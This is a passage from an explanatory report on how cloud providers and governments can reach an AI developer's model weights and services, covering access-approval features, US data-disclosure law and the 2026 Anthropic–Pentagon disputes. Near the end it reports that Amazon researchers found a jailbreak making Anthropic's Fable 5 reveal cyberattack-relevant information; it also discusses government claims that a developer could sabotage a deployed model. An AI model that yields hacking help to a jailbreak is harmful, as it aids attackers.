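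| AWS Nitro design | None | None | AWS says its operators have no way in | Covers virtual machines only | AWS |

### Who runs the gate?

The main objection to these features, based on the last column of the table, is that the provider operates the controls on its own access. A Lockbox request arises only when Microsoft's just-in-time service classifies an engineer's task as needing customer data. Microsoft's identity service checks whether the person who clicks "Approve" is really Tarn's approver. Microsoft's software then releases the permission, and Microsoft's log records the result. A single engineer, honest or not, faces controls that other people operate, but Microsoft's management could have the rules changed so that certain tasks create no request, have a login token issued in an approver's name, or have an entry left out of the log. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has done any of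 this, but Tarn could not tell from Customer Lockbox if it had.

Microsoft suggests that customers check whether it follows the approval process by comparing the notification emails with the request history in its administration website, and it also refers them to an auditor's report. But Microsoft both sends the emails and keeps the history. An access that never produced a request would be missing from both, so the comparison would not reveal it. When asked whether it can alter a customer's list of approvers, Microsoft replies that only the customer's Global Administrators can decide who approves. But that rule is enforced by Entra, the identity system that Microsoft runs. Intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023, which showed that Microsoft's identity system can accept a login that no customer authorised.

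Google's use of cryptography helps only a little. Access Approval signs each request so that a customer can detect tampering, but Google manages the signing key by default, so the signature protects against tampering by anyone except Google. A customer can supply its own signing key, even one held outside Google, which should make an approval much harder to forge. However, Google still does not have to request approval in the cases it has excluded.

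Even so, there is a good case for these features, because most threats do not come from a provider's management. Requiring approval from someone at another company makes an attack by a disloyal engineer harder. An engineer who wants Tarn's weights has to invent a reason, get past the automatic check, perhaps persuade a manager, and then persuade somebody at Tarn, who may ask why there is no ticket.

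The logs are useful in themselves if the customer copies them elsewhere. A customer can feed Google's entries into its own security monitoring software. Once Tarn has copied an entry to a machine that Google does not control, Google can no longer rewrite that copy. To hide the access, Google would have had to suppress the entry from the start, which takes more planning than deleting it later because somebody has to decide in advance which access to hide.

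An access record may also help in a contract dispute. Tarn's lawyers could point to an entry showing access for a reason the provider had not set out in advance, or to outside evidence of an access that was never recorded. The strength of their argument would depend on the contract. Technical documentation is a weak substitute for a contract term because the provider can edit it, as Microsoft did with its emergency exclusion.

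The gate also offers some protection when the provider acts as an institution, though this is hard to measure. An order to open Tarn's storage could look like routine work if there were no gate, but with one in place, somebody at the provider has to bypass a control that the company has advertised to its customers. That person will probably understand what this means, and might refuse or tell a journalist. However, if one engineer and one reviewer are enough to change the just-in-time service's rules, very few people are in a position to refuse, and neither Microsoft nor Google publishes how many.

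Tarn should therefore turn the feature on, since it lowers the chance that a lone employee of the provider steals the weights. But Tarn should not count it as a safeguard independent of the provider, because it hardly affects the chance that the provider itself takes the weights.

### Ordinary failures

Customer Lockbox and Access Approval can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with a hostile provider.

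Some approvers hold too much power. In Azure, only a Global Administrator can answer a tenant request, and that role can also turn Customer Lockbox on and change much else in the organisation. A customer that wants a second person to be able to refuse requests must create another account with all of those powers, although Microsoft advises keeping the number of Global Administrators low. Anyone who steals such an account can approve requests and misuse its other powers. The dedicated approver role solves this for subscriptions. For tenants, Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft was preparing an Entra Customer Lockbox Approver role with a single permission, but that Microsoft's documentation still required a Global Administrator. Google has a separate approver role, but it also has a role that can both approve requests and edit the settings. A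 customer that carelessly assigns that role lets one person switch the approval requirement to audit-only.

A customer's good security practice can leave nobody able to answer a Lockbox request. Many organisations use Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, which gives administrators a powerful role only when they activate it for a task. Customer Lockbox recognises only roles that are active before it starts to process a request. If nobody at Tarn is permanently an Owner, an administrator who activates the role after a request arrives cannot answer that request. Microsoft's engineer stays out, but Tarn's machine stays broken until the engineer asks again. Tarn can avoid this by giving one person the narrow approver role permanently.

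These features also do not cover every service. Topedia counted 42 Azure services that support Lockbox requests. Microsoft's list includes virtual machines, storage, the Kubernetes service that manages large groups of programs, and Azure's OpenAI service, which are the ones an AI developer is most likely to need. It omits Azure Machine Learning, a service for training models, and Key Vault, which stores encryption keys. Microsoft's staff may have no ordinary way to reach data in some of the missing services, but a customer cannot tell from the list which ones. Google Cloud's *Supported services* includes rented virtual machines and the company's own AI chips, but it covers Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and serving models, only in part. Support staff can also read the text of queries in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, without necessarily triggering a request, and that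 text may reveal a lot about what a developer is working on.

Approval can also become routine, because an administrator who gets frequent requests, nearly all of them legitimate, tends to stop reading them. Miller warns Azure customers about "alert fatigue" and advises them to send requests only to the people who need to see them. Google has had the same problem. When it introduced audit-only mode, Harrison (2025) explained in *Introducing audit-only mode for Access Transparency* that administrators had been reviewing access to sensitive and non-sensitive data alike, which added to their work. In this mode, a customer can watch the log, revoke access after seeing something suspicious, and require approval for that resource from then on. This is reasonable for a company that mainly wants a record, but it is a poor fit for model weights, because revoking access does not remove copies that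 someone has already made.

Customers can also automate the decision. Google allows a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, to hold the approver role. Tarn could use one to reject any request without a matching ticket, which would be a stricter check than most tired people apply, but it could also use one to approve every request.

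## What data can a government compel a cloud provider to hand over?

Customers cannot use Customer Lockbox or Access Approval to refuse a legal demand, so what a government can obtain from a cloud provider depends on the law and on what the provider is able to hand over. US law matters most because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American companies. US police and prosecutors mainly use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress amended in 2018 through the CLOUD Act. Intelligence agencies have separate powers, with more secrecy and less involvement by judges.

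### The Stored Communications Act

The US Constitution protects a person's home against unreasonable searches, but *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) points out that an internet user has no physical home online, only an account on somebody else's computer. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act to give data in such accounts some protection by statute. The Act forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing them, except in listed cases where they may or must.

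The current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). It covers electronic communication services, such as email hosts, and "remote computing services", which offer computer storage or processing to the public. A company that rents out storage and virtual machines is clearly a remote computing service.

Investigators need stronger legal authority for what a customer has stored (the "contents") than for information about the customer (the "records").

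| Legal process | What investigators must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime | Contents and records |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge must find specific facts suggesting that the data are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Records; under the wording of the Act, also contents in a remote computing service, with notice to the customer |
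| Subpoena | No judge has to approve it in advance | Name, address, session times, network addresses and payment details; under the wording of the Act, also contents in a remote computing service, with notice to the customer |

Prosecutors usually get a warrant for the contents of cloud customers' stored files, although the Act appears to let them use a subpoena. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of a person's email, and the large providers have generally insisted on one for contents ever since. The case did not concern a company's stored files, however.

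A warrant is harder to get, but the government does not have to tell the customer about it, and an officer does not have to be present when the provider carries it out. The provider's staff find and copy the data, using the kinds of internal access they use for repairs and investigations.

Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, before any court has considered the matter. If Tarn, the invented developer, deleted an old model during that time, the provider might still have to keep a copy.

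The Act also lets a provider disclose contents voluntarily in some cases, such as to protect its own rights or property, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure to a government body. An official could describe a dangerous AI model as such an emergency, and a provider that agreed would not need a court order. The provider is free to refuse, so this exception matters most when the provider sympathizes with the official or fears the government.

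### An email account in Dublin

The Act did not originally specify whether it applied to data stored abroad. *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018), from the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research body, describes how the question reached the Supreme Court.

In 2013 federal investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft email account that they believed drug traffickers were using. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. The emails were in a data centre in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to produce them, although it accepted that it could retrieve them from the United States. A district court held the company in contempt. In 2016 the Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Microsoft Corporation v. United States of America*, because US laws normally apply only within the country unless Congress says otherwise.

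The Justice Department appealed to the Supreme Court, asking it to decide whether a provider must comply with a warrant for emails within its control even if it has chosen to store them abroad. Congress settled the question before the Court ruled by passing the CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March 2018, less than a month after the Court heard the case. The government then obtained a new warrant under the amended law, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

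The new provision, section 2713 of Title 18, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The test is whether the company holds or controls the data, because a disk's location has little bearing on who can read it. A provider may move files between countries to balance its load, and an employee on another continent may be able to open them. After the 2016 ruling, prosecutors complained that only Google's US staff could open its customers' email accounts, while Google could not reliably tell which foreign country held a given message. A rule based on location might therefore have put some evidence beyond the reach of every country's police.

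A US court therefore needs authority over the provider, and the provider needs control of the data. BSA, a software industry group, explains that the first condition does not depend on where the provider has its headquarters. A European company with enough business in the United States may have to comply, and an American company's data centre in Frankfurt is not exempt because it is in Germany. (Whether a separately owned European operator can take the data out of an American company's control is a harder question.)

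### What the CLOUD Act did not do

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to respond to the same warrants, orders and subpoenas as before. It gives US officials no right to enter a provider's systems and browse, although some descriptions suggest they can now look at anything stored with an American company. When the Justice Department published its 2019 white paper on the Act, it said this requirement gave US law enforcement no "new authority to acquire data".

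That statement is accurate only on the Department's own reading of the earlier law. The Department thought the 2016 ruling was a mistake and that the CLOUD Act restored what providers had routinely done before the ruling. But the Act made a real difference to foreign customers. Because a federal appeals court had read the old law differently, prosecutors in New York could not use one of these warrants between 2016 and 2018 to make Microsoft produce emails stored in Dublin, and after the Act they could.

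According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the white paper also describes the Act as "encryption neutral". The Act neither gives officials a new power to make a provider decrypt data nor protects encrypted data. If Tarn's provider holds an encrypted file and its key, both may be within its control, but if someone else holds the key, the provider may have only unreadable data to hand over.

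### Similar powers elsewhere

The Justice Department says the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires every member state to be able to compel providers in its territory to disclose data they control, wherever the data are stored. American law's similar reach is therefore less unusual than the debate about it suggests.

Since 2019, British judges have been able to order companies abroad to produce electronic data for a criminal investigation if the United Kingdom has a suitable agreement with the other country. It has one with the United States, which was the first agreement the US signed under the CLOUD Act. Before that agreement, British police normally had to ask the US government for help and wait for a US court to review the request. *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*, a legal note, cites an average of ten months for successful requests.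 British authorities can now send an order straight to an American provider. The order has to concern a serious crime and cannot target Americans, but no US official reviews it individually. So a developer outside the United States that uses an American host may have to consider British orders as well as American ones.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer than the American Act. It requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and it has no separate tiers for contents and records.

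### Foreign-intelligence orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time. The agencies then choose the individual targets themselves and send providers compulsory "directives". The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the privacy group anoni.net.

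An American company cannot be a target under Section 702 because FISA counts it as a "US person". If Tarn were American, agencies could still collect its foreign users' messages, perhaps including their conversations with its model, from the company that stores them. The government could target a foreign developer if it expected to gain foreign intelligence. However, agencies select targets by identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, which are better suited to finding messages than model weights. No public evidence shows that any agency has used Section 702 to obtain a model.

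In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change let the government compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The change probably made little difference to the hyperscalers, because the earlier definition already covered remote computing services. It may matter more to a developer that keeps its own servers in another company's building, since that company may now have to help too.

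Section 702 has since lapsed, though collection continues. It was due to expire on 30 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities*. A short extension postponed the expiry, and Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June. Existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers have said that the court approved a new one-year authorisation in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

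Providers can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, which can order them to comply and hold them in contempt if they do not. They keep their protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the court enforced directives issued under an earlier law that had expired. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail.

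Congress has not agreed on a replacement. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House approved an extension to April 2029 by 235 to 191, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill. If nothing passes, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

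The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not help a foreign developer, because agencies could still collect and search its data without a warrant.

### National security letters and gag orders

A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. A senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use it to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls, but not stored files.

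The U.S. Code leaves some doubt about whether the FBI can request other records. It gives providers a general duty to comply with requests for "electronic communication transactional records", which might include logs of who contacted whom, but its list of what the FBI may request omits these records. Even if the FBI can request only what is on the list, a letter could reveal who was behind an account that a developer had opened under a discreet name.

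The FBI can also forbid the provider to mention the letter if an official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The provider may still tell its lawyers and the staff it needs to carry out the request, and it can ask a court to review the ban. The customer cannot challenge the letter or the ban because they do not know about the letter.

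A judge decides whether a provider must keep an ordinary warrant, subpoena or court order secret. The judge must issue a non-disclosure order, often called a gag order, if there is reason to believe that disclosure would endanger a person, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or seriously harm an investigation. The Act sets no maximum duration, so the order can last as long as the judge considers appropriate. Microsoft sued over the practice in 2016 and dropped the case the next year, after the Justice Department adopted a policy telling prosecutors to limit most such orders to one year.

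### Are model weights the "contents" of a communication?

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act with messages and outsourced data processing in mind. No reported court decision appears to settle how the Act applies to model weights, so the answer has to come from the statute's wording.

There is a good argument that weights are contents. The Act protects material that a remote computing service holds for a customer if the customer sent it electronically, or if it was "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. If Tarn uploads text to rented machines and trains a model on it, the weights result from computer processing of that text, much as a payroll company's output in 1986 resulted from processing its client's figures. If Tarn trains the model elsewhere and uploads the finished weights, the argument is simpler, because Tarn sent the weights themselves electronically.

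A lawyer could argue that a table of numbers is not a communication, because it does not convey a message from one person to another. Training data raise a further difficulty, because if Tarn's rented machines download web pages directly, the data may not have come "from" Tarn.

The provider's own rights over the model could matter more. The Act protects material in a remote computing service only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access the contents for other services. An ordinary rental meets these conditions, but a provider may not meet them if it has a licence to use the developer's model in its own products, or if it examines traffic on its platform for its own purposes. The Act also covers only services offered "to the public", so it may not cover a data centre built for a single developer.

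A developer is probably better off if the Act covers its weights, even though the Act allows compelled disclosure. If the Act didn't cover them, prosecutors could still try an ordinary search warrant, or a grand jury subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance. The Act's ban on voluntary disclosure would not apply, and Tarn would have to rely on the Constitution, its contract and trade secret law.

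The table below applies the same reasoning to the other data Tarn keeps with its provider. The classifications are interpretations of the Act's wording, not settled law.

| Material | Likely status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights in rented storage | Contents | Whether numbers are a communication; whether the provider has its own right to use them |
| Training data | Contents | Whether the data came from the customer |
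| Tarn's log of users' questions and the model's answers | Contents | Little, because the log reproduces messages |
| The provider's log of logins and administrative actions | Records | Entries that include text written by Tarn's staff |
| Rules for an output filter, in Tarn's own files | Contents | Same as for weights |
| Settings for an output filter that the provider runs | Unclear, perhaps records | Whether a setting is Tarn's material or a fact about its account |

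The last row matters to a developer whose model runs on a provider's own platform. If filter settings are records, an investigator can obtain them without notifying the customer by using a section 2703(d) order, which has a lower legal standard than a warrant. A developer that uses the provider's filter for convenience may therefore be giving the settings weaker legal protection than they would have in the developer's own file. Anyone who knows the settings can look for questions that the filter will miss.

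Even if weights are contents, a warrant for them requires probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. That could be true if a competitor accused Tarn of stealing its model, or if someone had used the model in an attack. A government that only wanted a powerful model for its own use would not meet the test. But a judge decides whether the test is met when investigators request the warrant, normally without hearing from the customer. A copy of the weights obtained as evidence can also be run as well as the original.

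### The customer's protections

Tarn's best protection is to receive the demand directly, because its own lawyers can then contest it. In 2017 the Justice Department advised prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business rather than its cloud provider, unless that would compromise the investigation. BSA supports the same approach, arguing that cloud companies often know little about what their business customers store. Microsoft says it tries to redirect demands to the customer.

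This advice works well when the customer is a bystander, such as a bank whose employee is under investigation, but badly when investigators suspect the customer's own management, because they can then say that contacting the customer would compromise the case. A developer in a serious conflict with its government would probably be in that position. The advice is also only a policy for prosecutors, so it does not bind intelligence agencies, and the Department can change it.

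A provider that receives a demand has to decide whether to contest it. A court can cancel or narrow a section 2703(d) order that covers an unusually large amount of data or imposes an undue burden. Microsoft refused for years to hand over the Dublin emails, even after a court held it in contempt. But the Act protects providers from lawsuits when they comply with valid legal process, so they risk less by complying than by refusing.

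The CLOUD Act added a further ground for objection, based on comity, or respect for another country's laws. A provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for contents if it reasonably believes that

- the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States; and
- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a foreign country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights.

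The court then weighs, among other things, the importance of the data to the investigation, the penalties the provider would face abroad and the customer's links to the United States. The provider normally does not have to hand anything over while the court decides. The provider can also tell the foreign government about a demand about one of that country's nationals or residents, even under a gag order.

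This protection is useful for a British developer. It does not cover American developers or those in countries without an agreement, and in those countries a developer's provider has to rely on older and vaguer principles of comity. The Act gives the right to the provider, so a customer that wants its provider to object should put that in the contract.

The customer can contest some demands itself. If investigators use a subpoena or court order to obtain contents and have the provider make a backup copy, the customer normally has 14 days after notice to ask a court to stop the disclosure. The government can delay that notice by 90 days at a time. This procedure doesn't apply to warrants, which investigators usually need for contents.

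A customer can sue after an unlawful disclosure. The minimum award is $1,000 against a provider that knowingly broke the Act, or $10,000 against the US government for a wilful violation. A provider that relied in good faith on a court order has a complete defence. Damages are a poor remedy for stolen weights, because paying them does not stop a government from running a model it has copied.

### What the published figures leave out

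Large providers publish transparency reports that count government demands, but most of the accounts targeted belong to individuals. The most relevant figure for a developer is from AWS, which said in 2025 that no demand since 2020 had led it to give the US government business or government customers' content stored outside the United States.

If that is right, fears that US prosecutors routinely collect European companies' files from AWS are exaggerated. But the statement does not cover records of any kind, demands from other governments, or content stored inside the United States, where many AI developers train their models. The count also includes only disclosures, so it does not show how often AWS received a demand and persuaded the government to withdraw it or go to the customer.

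Secret national-security demands are even harder to count. US law lets companies publish them only in broad ranges, so a company that reports between 0 and 249 demands may have received none. The reports also omit how much data each demand covered. A warrant for a storage account counts once, whether it yields a single email or a complete set of model weights.

So the figures are fair evidence that governments do not often compel providers to disclose business customers' content, at least across borders. They are much weaker evidence about a leading AI developer, which may hold one of the few files a government would make an exceptional effort to obtain.

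### Reading is not changing

The Stored Communications Act requires providers to preserve, back up and disclose data. It lets the government use one of the four powers a provider has over its customers' safeguards, the power to read. After Tarn's provider complies with a warrant, Tarn's output filter, release approvals and monitoring program work as before, but they do not cover any copy of the weights the government has taken.

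Disclosing a secret key can also allow impersonation. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to give the FBI the private key that protected all its users' connections. The owner eventually handed it over and closed the service. An appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against Lavabit in 2014, but did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the key, because the company had not raised its main objections in time. No public case shows a government obtaining a hyperscaler's signing keys this way, but the theft of a Microsoft key in 2023 shows how much access such a key could give.

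Section 702 is less clearly limited to handing over data, because a directive can require a provider to give an agency the help it needs to collect communications. That help might include changing the provider's systems, but the purpose must still be collection. An order to route traffic around Tarn's filter, replace its model or switch off its monitoring would need a different legal basis.

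## Can a government or a provider stop or alter an AI service?

A government can interfere with the service a developer runs only by getting somebody to switch it off or change how it works. Copying the model's weights does not affect the service.

An order to stop forbids a company from supplying a product or serving a customer. Sanctions and export controls work this way, and a cloud provider can obey them easily because it already has the tools to close an account. An order to change or assist demands more, because the company may have to write software, remove a protection or supply its product on terms it has refused, and the government needs a law that lets it force the company's engineers to work for it. Officials can also press a company without an order, for instance by hinting that it will lose contracts, which leaves a judge much less to review. Journalists, employees and investors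 can put similar pressure on a provider.

Two disputes in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, involved all of these methods. In the first, the government wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on its model. In the second, it thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing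 law had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that if they did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The government did not dispute this account. Anthropic called the threats "inherently contradictory" because the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

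Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and all three offer Claude on their platforms. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement required them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It might also have applied to their shareholdings, since Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists Google and Amazon Web Services as each owning at least 10% of its stock. The providers would have withheld their machines from Anthropic to protect their other business, so the government would not have needed to seize a server or serve an order on a data centre.

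Anthropic replied the same day that Hegseth had no such power. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it cited section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, under which the Defense Secretary can exclude a risky supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic said that a designation under this section could cover only the use of Claude in Defense Department contracts, not contractors' use of it for other customers.

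The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than the announcement. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, said it would follow the president's and the Department's direction and look for other AI suppliers.

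No cloud provider appears to have stopped renting machines to Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that the general ban on commercial activity had no basis in statute, but in March its lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Department could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that disobeyed. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A threat without legal force can still cost a developer business, and a host with less to gain from Anthropic than Amazon or Google might have given in.

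### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as well as under section 3252. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal court in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the company, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military, had grown hostile in the press, and could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The Pentagon said publicly that no supplier could "insert itself into the chain of command" and limit what the military may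 lawfully do with a technology it depends on.

The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no reason to believe that a company that openly insisted on contract terms would secretly sabotage or subvert one. It concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Department weakened its own case when Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say of the contract that "we are very close here".

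The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial loss. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

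The two laws are worded differently. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, because the definition depends on what Anthropic did.

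This ruling lets the Department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in the Department's work. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the government or require cloud providers to drop Anthropic as a customer. But the reasoning could reach well beyond this case, because many developers train models to refuse some requests, and such safeguards may themselves count as supply-chain risks. According to another National Law Review article, the law could now be used against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

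In October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to reconsider the ruling (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

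### Who controls Claude in a military cloud?

Michael's accusation that Anthropic could disable Claude in wartime led the company to explain in court how little control it has. Its explanation is some of the best public evidence on who has authority over a model after its developer hands it over.

In a sworn declaration in March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote that "Anthropic does not have the access required to disable the technology" (quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later accepted a fuller version of this evidence, which the government had not rebutted.

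- Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or its main contractor, and cannot access, alter or shut it down afterwards.
- It cannot see what military users ask Claude. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene.
- The model does not change by itself. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Department test before the Department uses it.
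- The ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is only a contract term. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic, accused of planning sabotage, had an obvious interest in saying that it had no access. The government had strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, yet it relied on his description of the tests in its own argument. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

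Anthropic influences the model earlier, during training. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was more interested in the models the Department would need later than in a "kill switch" for the current one. "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Writing for the majority, he later relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

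Amazon's role is less certain. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), a short summary of Ramasamy's declaration, says that updates would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. It identifies the provider as Amazon Web Services, which the declaration apparently did not name. The California court confirmed that cloud providers help test new models, but did not say that their approval is required. A right of approval would let Amazon block a new version of Claude, even one that corrected a dangerous fault.

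Ramasamy described what Anthropic could not do, and the court made no finding about what Amazon could do. Still, someone other than Anthropic has to run the machines and be able to switch them off. If the Department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could rely only on a contract, without being able to check compliance, and on any tendency to refuse that it had trained into the model. The Department or its cloud provider would control the other safeguards, even though they were meant to restrain the Department.

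### Orders to change a product

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel a change. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The government chose the designation instead, so no court decided whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects.

How easily an AI company can be forced to remove a restriction might depend on what kind it is. Making Anthropic drop the two contract terms would have required new paperwork but no engineering. A restriction trained into Claude would be much harder to remove by order, because Anthropic's researchers would have to retrain the model, and they could do it badly or resign.

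A government could also go to the provider. Suppose it wanted Tarn, the invented developer, to loosen its output filter, and Tarn refused. If Tarn's provider serves the model on its own platform, the provider's engineers could turn off the filter without Tarn's help. It is unclear whether the government could force them to do so under American law. In 2016 a federal magistrate used the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work, to order Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple would have had to write software that disabled the phone's protection against repeated guesses at its passcode. It refused, arguing that the court had no power to make it do this work. The Justice Department dropped the case when someone else unlocked the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

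The United Kingdom's law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judge's approval, give a communications company a "technical capability notice", which can require the company to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice.

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice to obtain access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts them with keys Apple does not hold. Apple could not lawfully confirm the report. Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and repeated that it had never built a "backdoor" and never would. It also challenged the government before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop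 the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new notice limited to British users' data.

Apple's response weakened its British users' protection, but it did so publicly, so they could move their files or stop making backups. If Apple had complied secretly, they would have kept believing that nobody else could read their data. The British power concerns access to communications and would be poorly suited to ordering changes to a chatbot's filter, but it shows that a democratic government can order a company to alter a safeguard and forbid it to tell the people who rely on that safeguard.

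### The June directive

Anthropic's second dispute began with Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a general-use version of Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against being used for hacking.

Amazon researchers testing Fable found a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to evade its safeguards, that gave them information useful in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials, who encouraged him to call the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy called him that day.

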